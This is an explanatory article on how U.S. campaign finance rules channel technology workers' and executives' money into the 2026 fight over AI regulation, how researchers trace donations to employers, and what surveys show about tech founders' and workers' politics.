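# Technology workers' political donations and their influence on AI policy

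## How campaign money works in the United States and who is giving over AI

Private donors, including technology workers, pay for most election campaigns in the United States. Since 2025, some of the technology industry's money has gone toward influencing how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). By mid-August 2026, committees focused on AI had raised $107 million for the 2026 elections and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races, according to a tracking project cited in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Much of the money came from a few companies, founders and investors. Ordinary employees usually donate through other channels, which have much lower limits.

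### Four routes for the money

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the campaign finance rules for congressional and presidential races. A political action committee (PAC) is a group that collects money to spend on elections.

| Route | Who may give | Limit, 2025–26 | What the public can see | Who controls the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to a candidate | Individuals and PACs, but not companies | $3,500 per election from a person; $5,000 from most PACs | Name, employer and occupation of anyone whose gifts total more than $200 | The candidate's campaign |
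| Corporate PAC | Individuals, chiefly the company's own shareholders and salaried staff | $5,000 a year from a person | The same details, plus every gift the PAC makes to a candidate | The PAC, which the company may control |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other committees | None | Donors' names, though a donor can be another organization | The super PAC, without the candidate |
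| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals, companies and other organizations | None | Usually no donors at all | The group's leaders |

The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the limits on contributions to candidates and PACs. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025).

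A corporate PAC, legally called a "separate segregated fund" (SSF), may not give candidates the corporation's own money. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* bars a company from putting its own funds into its PAC or reimbursing employees' contributions through bonuses. The company may control the PAC and pay its running and fundraising costs, according to the FEC's *Making disbursements as an SSF or connected organization*. It may ask only its shareholders and its executive and administrative staff for contributions. As a rule of thumb, those staff are generally the employees who are exempt from the federal wage-and-hour law (Ricciardelli 2024, *Annual Political Law Seminar*). Most salaried software engineers could therefore be asked to give, but those who do leave the choice of candidates to others.

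A super PAC may not give a federal candidate anything. Instead, it makes independent expenditures, mostly advertisements that urge a vote for or against someone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, last updated in 2016, spending is independent only if the spender and the campaign do not communicate about certain strategic information or about timing. Whether a given advertisement breaks that rule depends on the circumstances and can be hard to settle.

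The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors as prohibited donors. The contractor ban matters in this industry because many large technology companies sell to the government, but it does not stop their executives or engineers from giving their own money.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that exists to promote "social welfare". The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets it take part in campaigns as long as politics is not its primary activity. Since 2020 these groups have not had to disclose their large donors' names even to the IRS, though they must keep the names on file (Proskauer, *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Nonprofit Donor Disclosure Requirements*, 2020). They must give the FEC a donor's name only in narrow cases, such as when someone gives specifically to pay for election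 advertising.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI regulation, does not publish its donors. Its head, Brad Carson, said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to it, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). There is no public list to confirm this or to show how many employees gave and how much.

Donors can also give through political parties, and the Supreme Court widened this route in June 2026 by removing the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections* (2026). Before the ruling, the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) warned that removing the caps would give candidates control of money from donors who can give a party up to $310,100 a year, almost 90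 times the limit on a gift to a candidate. The Brennan Center had asked the court to keep the caps, but its arithmetic is correct.

These limits apply only to federal races. States set their own rules for governor and legislative races, and those rules vary widely. Virginia, for example, has no limit on donations to candidates.

### Why a company can fund a super PAC but not a candidate

Since the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the law has distinguished between giving money to a candidate and spending money on a candidate's behalf. The government may cap contributions because a candidate might promise a vote in exchange for one. The court thought spending that the candidate does not control was less likely to buy such a promise.

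*Citizens United v. FEC*, decided in January 2010, extended this reasoning to companies. A non-profit corporation wanted to offer a film about Hillary Clinton through cable video-on-demand shortly before the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for that kind of message. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. According to the FEC's summary, it held that independent expenditures, including those by corporations, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The ruling left in place the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates and the requirement that those who pay for election advertising report it.

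Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. It held that the $5,000 cap on individuals' gifts to such groups therefore violated the First Amendment. SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals, but that summer the FEC applied the logic of both rulings to other groups. This created super PACs, which can take money from companies as well as individuals.

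The trial court in *SpeechNow* was not persuaded by this argument and refused to suspend the cap. According to the FEC's account of the case, the court reasoned that nominally independent groups had kept close ties to the parties in 2004 and were well placed to sell access to politicians. The appeals court disagreed, and its view is now the law. But a court ruling cannot settle the empirical question of whether officeholders are influenced by millions of dollars they did not ask for.

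The FEC has done almost no enforcement throughout the 2026 campaign. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, and it has had fewer since the spring of 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported two commissioners in early December 2026 and a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for bringing a case. Committees still have to file reports, but a complaint that a super PAC had coordinated with a candidate would have joined the backlog.

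### Two gifts, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives $3,500 to a candidate for the House of Representatives.

1. The engineer pays through the campaign's website and, because the gift is above $200, states an employer and an occupation.
2. The campaign counts the money toward the primary. The engineer has now reached the limit for that election, and may give another $3,500 for the general election.
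3. The campaign lists the gift in its next regular report to the FEC, with the engineer's name, employer and occupation beside it.
4. The candidate's staff spend the money on whatever they like: salaries, travel, advertising.

The employer has no part in any of this, although its name ends up in the public record.

If an executive at the same company gave $1 million to a super PAC, 286 engineers would each have to give the maximum for one election to match it.

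1. The super PAC accepts the whole sum and reports the executive as its source.
2. It passes the $1 million to an affiliated super PAC, perhaps one with a name aimed at voters of one party. The affiliate's report lists the first super PAC as the donor, and the executive's name does not appear there.
3. The affiliate buys television time to attack a House candidate, without consulting the candidate's opponent.
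4. The affiliate reports the purchase to the FEC, naming the candidate it opposes. The advertisement carries the affiliate's name.

A viewer can find out who paid, but has to go through the tedious process of finding the affiliate's filings, seeing the transfer, and then looking up the first super PAC. Once that super PAC has pooled money from several donors, nobody can say whose dollars bought which advertisement. If the executive had instead given to a 501(c)(4) group that then funded the super PAC, the filings would normally show the group's name but not the executive's.

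Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Leading the Future, the largest network favoring lighter AI rules, works through super PACs that include "Think Big" and "American Mission." Its rival, Public First, has affiliates called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values," and none of these four groups has AI in its name.

### What the dispute is about

One camp wants laws that require developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, to plan for serious risks, publish the safeguards they use, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. It also wants states to be free to pass such laws while Congress has not.

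The other camp wants lighter rules and a single national standard. Its chief demand is federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state AI laws. It mainly argues that a company cannot sensibly build one product to fit many different state laws, and that the burden would slow American firms in a race with China.

Three state bills have been at the center of the argument:

- **SB 1047 (California, 2024)** would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
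- **SB 53 (California, 2025)** requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise the alarm, and it leaves out the shutdown requirement of SB 1047.
- **The RAISE Act (New York, 2025)** requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, which brought it closer to California's law.

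Much of the disagreement over pre-emption is about which form it should take. Congress could set safety rules as a minimum that states may exceed, or it could set rules and forbid states to go further. It could also block state laws without replacing them, which is roughly what Republicans attempted in 2025 by putting a moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. All but one senator voted to remove the moratorium.

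The two camps' stated positions are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both networks accept some regulation. Carson called pre-emption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if it came with a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as signed, yet it spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the bill and pushed for the stronger version. A donor's support for "a national framework" is therefore little guide to their position without details of what the framework would contain.

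### Employees, executives, founders and investors

A technology worker is anyone who works for a technology company, whether they write code, sell advertising or train models. It helps to distinguish between several kinds of donor that news reports often group together as "tech money" or "OpenAI money."

**Rank-and-file employees** neither run the company nor handle its relations with government. They give from their own pay or savings, usually within the limits on donations to candidates. **Executives** run the company, and may have business reasons for a gift as well as personal ones. **Founders** started the company and often own a large part of it, whether or not they still manage it. **Investors**, such as venture capital firms and their partners, own shares in companies where they do not work. The **company** is a separate donor when it spends its own funds.

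One person can belong to more than one group. Greg Brockman is both a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Joe Lonsdale co-founded the software company Palantir and now manages a venture capital firm. One person's influence can also appear under several headings. In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and another co-founder, gave $3,300, then the legal maximum, to each of two Republican senators. A few months later Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The gifts to the senators are direct contributions from an individual, but the $5 million is corporate money and would not turn up in a search for donors who work at OpenAI.

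The 2026 campaign gives a stronger reason to distinguish between the groups, because people connected to the same firm have funded opposite sides. Brockman is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, advertises support from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company and its chief executive have funded the same side. Jenkins reported $40 million from the company to Public First Action and $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, figures that do not include donations from Anthropic's engineers.

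## How donations are traced to employers

Anthropic's engineers donate under their own names, so the federal filings contain no company total for them. To report how much a company's employees gave, someone has to add up individual gifts and decide which donors work there. That decision is based on the employer and occupation that donors enter on the campaign's website. The campaign has to ask for this information but does not have to check it with the employer.

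### Matching names to companies

Donors write the same employer's name in different ways. One Anthropic engineer might type "Anthropic", another "Anthropic, PBC" and a third "Antropic". A researcher first cleans the entries by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation and legal endings such as "Inc." or "PBC" (public benefit corporation). The researcher then decides which of the cleaned names refer to the same company.

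A list of known spellings of employers' names is enough to study a handful of companies, but political scientists who study thousands need software. Stuckatz (2020), in *Political alignment between firms and employees in the United States*, linked 1,691,790 contribution records from 85,109 people to the donations of 874 corporate PACs. The study matched names by text similarity, a method in which software scores how alike two names are and the researcher accepts pairs that score above a chosen cutoff.

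A simple version of such a score splits each name into pairs of neighboring letters. "Anthropic" has eight: an, nt, th, hr, ro, op, pi and ic. The score is twice the number of pairs that two names share, divided by the total number of pairs in both. It ranges from 0 for names with no pairs in common to 1 for identical names.

| What the donor typed | After cleaning | Letter pairs | Shared with "anthropic" | Score |
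|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC | anthropic | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Antropic | antropic | 7 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Anthropologie | anthropologie | 12 | 6 | 0.60 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the researcher keeps the misspelling and rejects Anthropologie, a clothing retailer. With a cutoff of 0.5, the researcher would wrongly attribute donations from Anthropologie's shop managers to Anthropic, and with a cutoff of 0.9, would miss donations from the engineer who left out an "h". No cutoff helps when a company and its owner have unrelated names. "DeepMind" and "Alphabet" share no letter pairs, so the researcher has to know that Alphabet owns DeepMind.

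For *Political contributions by American inventors*, Short (2024) searched donation records for people named on American patents. Accepting only matches that were at least 99% likely to be right produced 30,603 inventors who had donated. Lowering the cutoff to 90% produced 35,778, about 17% more, though the study's findings held either way. Short also checked the links for more than 2,000 employer names by hand. Those employers accounted for almost 75% of the inventors' contributions, so the check covered the matches where a mistake would affect the results most.

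Donors' names can also be recorded inconsistently. The *Anthropic* page of an online tracker run by Transformer, a news publication about AI, has two entries for one researcher's gifts to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Alex Bores. It lists $240,000 from "Daniel Ziegler" and $550,000 from "Ziegler Daniel". The super PAC's total is still correct, but a ranking or count of donors would be wrong.

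### Sorting donors by rank and adding up

Researchers separate executives from rank-and-file employees by the occupation that donors entered. This is unreliable at AI companies, because "member of technical staff" can describe a new engineer or the head of a department. Jan Leike led Anthropic's alignment science team until May 2026, yet the filings list Leike as a researcher in some places and a member of technical staff in others. Another Anthropic donor is listed as an "executive" in donations to two candidates and as a "member of technical staff" in a donation to AnthroPAC, the company's employee-funded PAC. A count based on job titles alone will therefore include some senior people in the rank and file.

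Skipping this step can make a total misleading. In June 2026, Transformer's *OpenAI* page listed $12.6 million in "employee donations to federal candidates". Of that, $12.5 million was a single gift from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future, which is a super PAC, not a candidate. Gifts from everyone else on the page came to $103,550, less than 1% of the total.

### What the two public trackers count

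Transformer's tracker and a rival called Tech Influence Watch both publish running totals, but they include different people.

Transformer's tracker starts with employer names. Its software collects new FEC data every six hours and matches donors of any rank to AI companies, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. It follows a hand-picked set of committees with known ties to the AI industry. Its list of gifts to candidates also appears to be incomplete. In October 2026 the Anthropic page listed about $780,000 in gifts to seven candidates, although Transformer's reporters had counted more than $880,000 in staff donations by the end of March. The most likely explanation is that the tracker leaves out candidates who have little to do with AI.

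Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that is active in AI safety and has employees who donated to Bores. Transformer discloses this funding. Its tracker links each row to an FEC filing, so anyone can check the individual gifts, but outsiders have a harder time judging which committees and companies it chose to follow.

Molly White, a technology writer and software engineer, runs Tech Influence Watch as part of the newsletter Citation Needed. The site covers the AI and cryptocurrency industries. White adds companies by hand, along with their executives, senior employees and major investors, so the site counts donations from venture capitalists but not from junior engineers. In early November 2026 it listed $550,912 in direct contributions to Bores. That figure cannot be used to check a total for Anthropic's staff because it covers two industries and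 includes investors.

### Estimating a donor's politics

Researchers also use donation records to estimate what donors believe. The most widely used source is the Database on Ideology, Money in Politics, and Elections (DIME), which the political scientist Adam Bonica created at Stanford University. It places donors and candidates on one left–right scale based only on who gave to whom. The method assumes that people mostly give to candidates who share their views, so two candidates with many donors in common should have similar views.

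A donor's score is roughly the average score of the candidates they gave to, weighted by the size of the gifts. A candidate's score depends on the scores of their donors. Because each set of scores depends on the other, the software recalculates them alternately until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose negative scores are liberal and positive scores are conservative. An engineer whose only donation is $3,000 to a candidate who scores −1.0 also scores −1.0. The engineer then gives $1,000 to a moderate who scores +0.2 and sits on a committee that oversees the employer's business. The engineer's new score is the average of the two candidates' scores, weighted by dollars, or (3,000 × −1.0 + 1,000 × 0.2) ÷ 4,000 = −0.7. The score has moved toward the center, but the second gift may have had nothing to do with ideology.

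*How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz 2021), a study of 12,737 public companies, found that employees gave more to politicians whom their company's PAC supported, particularly to powerful moderates who were valuable to the company. Stuckatz warns that an employee's ideology score may therefore partly reflect the company's strategy. Short similarly found that since 2006 inventors have given increasingly to their employers' PACs, which are relatively centrist.

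This is probably a smaller problem for the staff of AI companies. OpenAI has no corporate PAC for employees to follow, and AnthroPAC had not yet chosen any candidates by late May 2026. A more basic limitation for AI policy is that the scores measure left and right. Leading the Future and Public First each support candidates from both parties, so a donor's position on that scale is weak evidence of whether they want AI regulated.

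### Where the totals go wrong

Employer totals miss most donors who fall below the $200 reporting threshold, although some committees list them anyway. AnthroPAC's reports, for example, include gifts of $50. The missing gifts make little difference to Anthropic's total, since the median gift to a campaign there was $3,500, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. They could matter more at a company where many thousands of employees each give $50 or $100.

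Transformer's reporters found $17,500 in donations that listed the donor as an OpenAI employee, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. A donation website that saves people's details could easily cause this mistake. The sum is nearly 6% of the roughly $300,000 the reporters counted for OpenAI's staff. In a comparison between the two companies, the error counts twice because the money is added to OpenAI's total and missing from Anthropic's.

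Matching donations by employer will usually miss a spouse who works elsewhere or has no job. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to the effort behind Leading the Future, according to Inc. (2026), but Transformer's OpenAI page in June listed only his half. Adding spouses by hand risks linking a company to donations they made for their own political reasons.

**Undisclosed gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.** Published totals usually leave out gifts to 501(c)(4) non-profits, which normally do not have to name their donors. Six people at Anthropic, including its chief executive, gave $3.15 million to the super PAC Public First. If they had given that money to the related non-profit, Public First Action, the total for Anthropic's staff would normally have been $3.15 million lower. The amount missed this way has no upper limit, unlike the gap left by small gifts. A published total is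 therefore a minimum for what employees gave to politics as a whole, even if it is nearly complete for gifts to candidates.

Money that moves between committees can be counted more than once. Some of the money that Anthropic's staff gave to Public First went on to another committee that backed Bores. If $1 million took this path, Public First would report receiving $1 million, and the second committee would report receiving $1 million and spending $1 million on advertisements. Adding up the receipts would give $2 million, and including the spending would give $3 million. Counting the money only once, either when it leaves the original donor or when a committee spends it on a race, avoids this error. The same problem applies to AnthroPAC, because its future donations to candidates will come from the employееs' gifts it reports as receipts.

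### Three totals for one candidate

Bores ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. News organizations published three totals for Anthropic employees' direct donations to his campaign.

| Who counted | Period covered | Donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's reporters | To the end of March 2026 | Not given for Bores alone | $186,000 |
| Mission Local | Filings from January 2025 to June 2026 | 45 | $254,000 |
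| Transformer's tracker | As listed in October 2026 | 47 | $263,000 |

The middle figure comes from *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. All three totals count donations from people who named Anthropic as their employer, and exclude super PACs.

Most of the difference is due to dates. Mission Local's count already included $68,000 of the $77,000 gap between the lowest and highest figures. The reporters' total stops at the end of March, nearly three months before the primary. Eleven employees each giving the $7,000 maximum between then and June would have been enough to produce the whole gap.

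The remaining difference between Mission Local's totals and the tracker's is $9,000 and two donors. New gifts probably don't explain it, since Bores was out of the race by July. Mission Local may have defined its period by when the campaign filed its reports, which would leave out gifts from the last weeks before the primary. The two organizations may also have matched names differently. One donor of $7,000 and one of $2,000 would account for the difference exactly, and the tracker lists donors of both amounts. However, Mission Local did not publish its list of 45 names, so this can't be confirmed.

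The tracker's rows add up to $263,000. Thirty people gave $7,000 each, fourteen gave $3,500, one gave $2,000 and two gave $1,000. Gifts too small to be listed are unlikely to change the total much. If 50 more employees gave $200 each, they would add $10,000, or less than 4%.

Listing the wrong employer for a donor could change the total by a similar amount. Transformer's June page for OpenAI included a donor who had given Bores $7,000, and its October page for Anthropic lists the same name beside gifts to other candidates. The donor may have changed jobs between the gifts. If they already worked at Anthropic when they gave to Bores, Anthropic's total should be $270,000.

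Even a completely accurate total would overstate how much money Bores could use in the primary, because half of every $7,000 contribution was for a general election that Bores did not reach. At most $158,000 of the $263,000 was available for the primary.

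## What technology workers and founders believe and which candidates they fund

An engineer who gave to Bores may have wanted stricter AI laws, or may just have preferred him to the other Democrats in the primary. The filings don't record donors' motives, but researchers can survey people about what they want from government. Technology founders and workers both lean strongly toward the Democrats, but founders disagree with the party about regulation, and some of the richest stopped supporting it in 2024.

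### What founders want from government

The best evidence on founders is a February 2017 survey reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). Broockman and his colleagues contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 (16%) answered. Of these, 603 were in the United States, most of them millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public. Only about 70 of the public sample were millionaires, so comparisons with wealthy people outside technology are based on few responses.

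Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8% had supported Donald Trump. Almost all (96%) favored same-sex marriage, 83% wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. More than half wanted more immigration.

The founders' answers on regulation were very different. About 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier. About 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. On a regulation scale from 0 to 1, founders scored within 0.05 points of Republican donors and were more conservative than ordinary Republicans.

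The researchers also asked people to choose between four combinations of views on regulating business and taxing the wealthy to pay for social programs.

| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight regulation, redistribution | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Light regulation, redistribution | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
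| Tight regulation, no redistribution | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Light regulation, no redistribution | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority chose both light regulation and redistribution. Just 23.5% of founders agreed that government should do nothing beyond defense and policing, even though people often call them libertarians. Among Republican donors, 68.4% agreed.

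### Values or self-interest

Founders have business reasons to dislike regulation. Broockman and colleagues argue that their values also matter, because people who already admire markets and entrepreneurs are more likely to start companies. Ferenstein, writing for Brookings, acknowledged a competing explanation, that founders are "opportunistically liberal."

One experiment used prices to test whether founders were only defending their own industry. A random half of each sample was asked whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half was asked a similar question about florists who raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's pricing fair and 96% said the same of the florists, whereas self-interest would have predicted more support for Uber. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public sample thought the florists were being unfair.

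A second experiment asked people how much they agreed that "Government regulation of business does more harm than good," but for some of them it replaced "business" with the name of an industry. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 4, calculated from the study's regression results. Higher numbers mean more hostility to regulation.

| Group | Business in general | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
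|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |

Naming technology raised founders' hostility to regulation by 0.28 points and Democratic donors' by 0.46, although most of those donors had no stake in the industry. Broockman and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that founders were not just protecting themselves. But in the same table, founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating business in general, and were less hostile to regulating banks. Self-interest could explain some of that pattern.

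The researchers then asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technology areas (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale where 0 means increase, 0.5 means stay the same and 1 means decrease, founders averaged about 0.28 for the non-technology areas and 0.35 for the technology areas. The Democratic donors and voters averaged 0.20 for the non-technology areas and 0.25 for the technology areas. Founders were less supportive of increasing regulation than Democrats by a similar amount in both cases, as the values argument predicts.

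Those averages are also well below 0.5, so the typical founder in this survey leaned toward more regulation of drones, self-driving cars and internet data than existed in 2017, even though the study is best known for founders' hostility to regulation. A general dislike of government rules is therefore a poor guide to someone's views on regulating a particular technology.

The last comparison used Stanford students, most of whom had no companies to protect. In March 2018, 57% of computer science majors chose light regulation with redistribution, close to the founders' 60%, while only 39% of biology majors did. Computer science majors also agreed with founders about Uber and the florists, but their views on labor unions were like those of other Democrats.

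Together these tests rule out the simplest self-interest explanation, that founders object only to rules on their own industry. They are weaker evidence against the broader explanation that business owners in any industry benefit from being free to set prices and fire people. The students' views are some evidence against this, but the students may have been thinking about their future careers, as Broockman and colleagues concede. The result on unions suggests that some of the founders' views develop once they have employees.

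### What workers believe

*Liberal and anti-establishment* (Selling and Strimling, 2023) compares technology workers with people in other sectors of the American economy. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling said that only arts and entertainment employees were more liberal, and that no sector's employees were more anti-establishment. The researchers use "anti-establishment" to mean a dislike of established authority, shown by rejection of mainstream media, the two-party system and well-known politicians.

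*Why AI is so alert to racism*, the Institute for Futures Studies' press release about the same research, ranks technology workers first for left-wing views, which conflicts with Selling's answer about the arts. It cites their disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020. *Google, Apple Employees Love Bernie Sanders* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that by April 2016 his previous campaign had raised more than $250,000 from Alphabet's employees, nearly $100,000 from Microsoft's and more than $85,000 from Apple's.

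According to Selling, technology executives are less conservative than executives elsewhere, but their employees are so liberal that the gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of the 18 sectors. Selling attributes the workers' views to their profession rather than their employers. It is unclear how programmers come to hold these views, but education and early exposure to online culture are two possible explanations.

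A more recent survey found a less lopsided workforce. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. About 52% called themselves left-leaning, 22% centrist and 14% right-leaning, while 12% would not say. Some of those who declined may have been reluctant conservatives, but even if all of them were, the left would outnumber the right by two to one. The sample is small, with only about 60 right-leaning respondents.

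In this survey, about 81% of developers said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced product design a fair amount or a great deal. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally likely to say so.

*Let that sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) used two large international surveys, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, to check whether programmers in other countries share American programmers' views, as they would be expected to if programming itself made people liberal and anti-establishment. Technology workers outside the United States tended to share the Americans' cultural liberalism, but generally not their economic views or their distrust of the establishment. Developers had more extreme preferences than their non-developer colleagues or other professionals.

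*The high-tech elite?*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Be'ery and Epstein, used European data from 2012 to 2020. It found that technology workers valued openness to change and individualism, but were neither completely distinct from other people nor all alike. The profession may therefore explain some of the cultural liberalism. The rest of the American pattern is probably due more to the country, or to the kinds of people who go into technology there.

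### Inventors and where they live

Donation records cover decades, unlike a survey taken at a single moment. Short linked 30,603 inventors to donations they made over 18 election cycles, from 1980 to 2014. Inventors are a broader group than technology workers, since patents can also cover drugs, crops and sneaker designs. Inventors in computing gave heavily to Democrats, while those in agriculture and resource extraction gave heavily to Republicans.

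In 1980, 68.5% of inventors who donated gave to Republicans, who received 73.3% of the money. By 2014, 62.9% of inventors who donated gave to Democrats, but Republicans still received 58.5% of the money because their donors gave more on average.

To test whether inventing had anything to do with the change, Short compared inventors with other donors of the same gender who worked for the same organization and lived in the same congressional district. Until 2006 inventors were just as likely as these colleagues to give to Democrats, and from 2008 they were slightly less likely. The party's gains among inventors therefore came mostly from where they lived. In 1992 Democratic donors at innovative companies lived in districts with quite different average ideologies, but by 2012 those differences had almost disappeared because the donors were concentrated in uniformly liberal places.

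Short's finding seems to contradict Selling's view that the profession matters most. The two are easier to reconcile if many of the colleagues in Short's comparison were engineers who had never filed a patent, because comparing engineers with each other cannot show whether engineers differ from other people. Short's data also end before Trump first ran for president, so they cannot show whether the industry's politics have changed since.

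### Founders and investors who backed Trump

Hostility to regulation gave some founders a reason to leave the Democrats once the Biden administration began to police their industry. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 survey, pointed to the government's antitrust case against Google. Malhotra also suspected that technology elites had moved right on newer issues such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but had no survey evidence of this.

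Many technology billionaires supported Republicans in 2024, according to a *Washington Post* analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans summarized by FlowingData (2025). The party had courted them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. Elon Musk was the most prominent, and the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen also backed Trump. Sam Altman was once a registered Democrat who gave mainly to liberals, including six-figure sums to support Joe Biden in 2020, according to Massoglia of the Brennan Center.

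Many other technology leaders continued to support Democrats. Fortune (2024) listed LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings among Kamala Harris's supporters, and Hastings reportedly gave $7 million to support her. The New York Review of Books reported that eight of the top 20 contributors to Biden's campaign before he withdrew came from Silicon Valley, and described Trump's supporters as still a minority of the technology elite.

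In *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, Steel (2026) used donations to estimate the politics of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 companies in all industries. The share of conservatives fell from about half in 2001 to 35% in 2022, while the share of liberals rose to 45%. Technology was among the industries that moved considerably left. When Steel extended the data through 2024, the overall shift had leveled off but not reversed.

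However, Steel found that the average dollar from corporate leaders still went to a recipient right of center, and that this tilt had grown around 2012. The figures show how a few large donors can make a group look more conservative than most of its members are. They cover every industry, so we can't tell from them how technology executives divided their money.

### Whether employees moved too

Several organizations have counted donations by employees of the largest technology companies. GovPredict, a political data company, found that more than 90% of the $40 million these employees gave over 14 years, starting in 2004, went to Democrats, according to Business Insider. The Alphabet figures below are also from GovPredict, as quoted in a 2018 opinion piece in The Washington Times. The figures for 2018 to 2022 come from The Information's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (2022). The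 2024 figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025).

| Election cycle | Donors | Republican share |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Alphabet employees | 19% |
| 2016 | Alphabet employees | At most 6% |
| 2018 | Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta employees | 8% |
| 2020 | The same four companies | 5% |
| 2022, before the election | The same four companies | 15% |
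| 2024 | The communications and electronics sector | At most about 20% |

Counting donations only from employees of a few West Coast giants exaggerates how Democratic technology workers are. Broockman and colleagues charted donations from everyone who worked for technology companies between 1990 and 2016, and the Democratic share stayed between roughly 40% and 65%.

The table shows Republicans gaining ground after 2020, but the gains may not last or reflect a change among engineers. The last figure covers a larger sector, though that is not the only reason for it, since the Journal reported a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft in 2024. But Republicans had done at least as well at Alphabet in 2010, another midterm year under a Democratic president, and lost those gains by 2016. The shares also count dollars, so a few executives who write large checks can shift them even if the engineers'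 donations don't change.

The choice between Harris and Trump is a clearer test because everyone had the same two options. Reuters' *US tech workers show strong support for Harris* (2024) reported donations that OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, had compiled by early September. Alphabet employees had given Harris more than $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump, according to a syndicated article in the Starkville Daily News. India West published figures for four other companies.

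| Company | To Harris | To Trump | Harris's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | 97% |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | 95% |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 | 93% |
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 | 90% |

OpenSecrets includes owners and family members in these totals, so they don't measure rank-and-file donations alone. Still, the totals make it very unlikely that employees who donate shifted heavily toward Trump. Donation records would miss any workers who changed their minds but gave no money.

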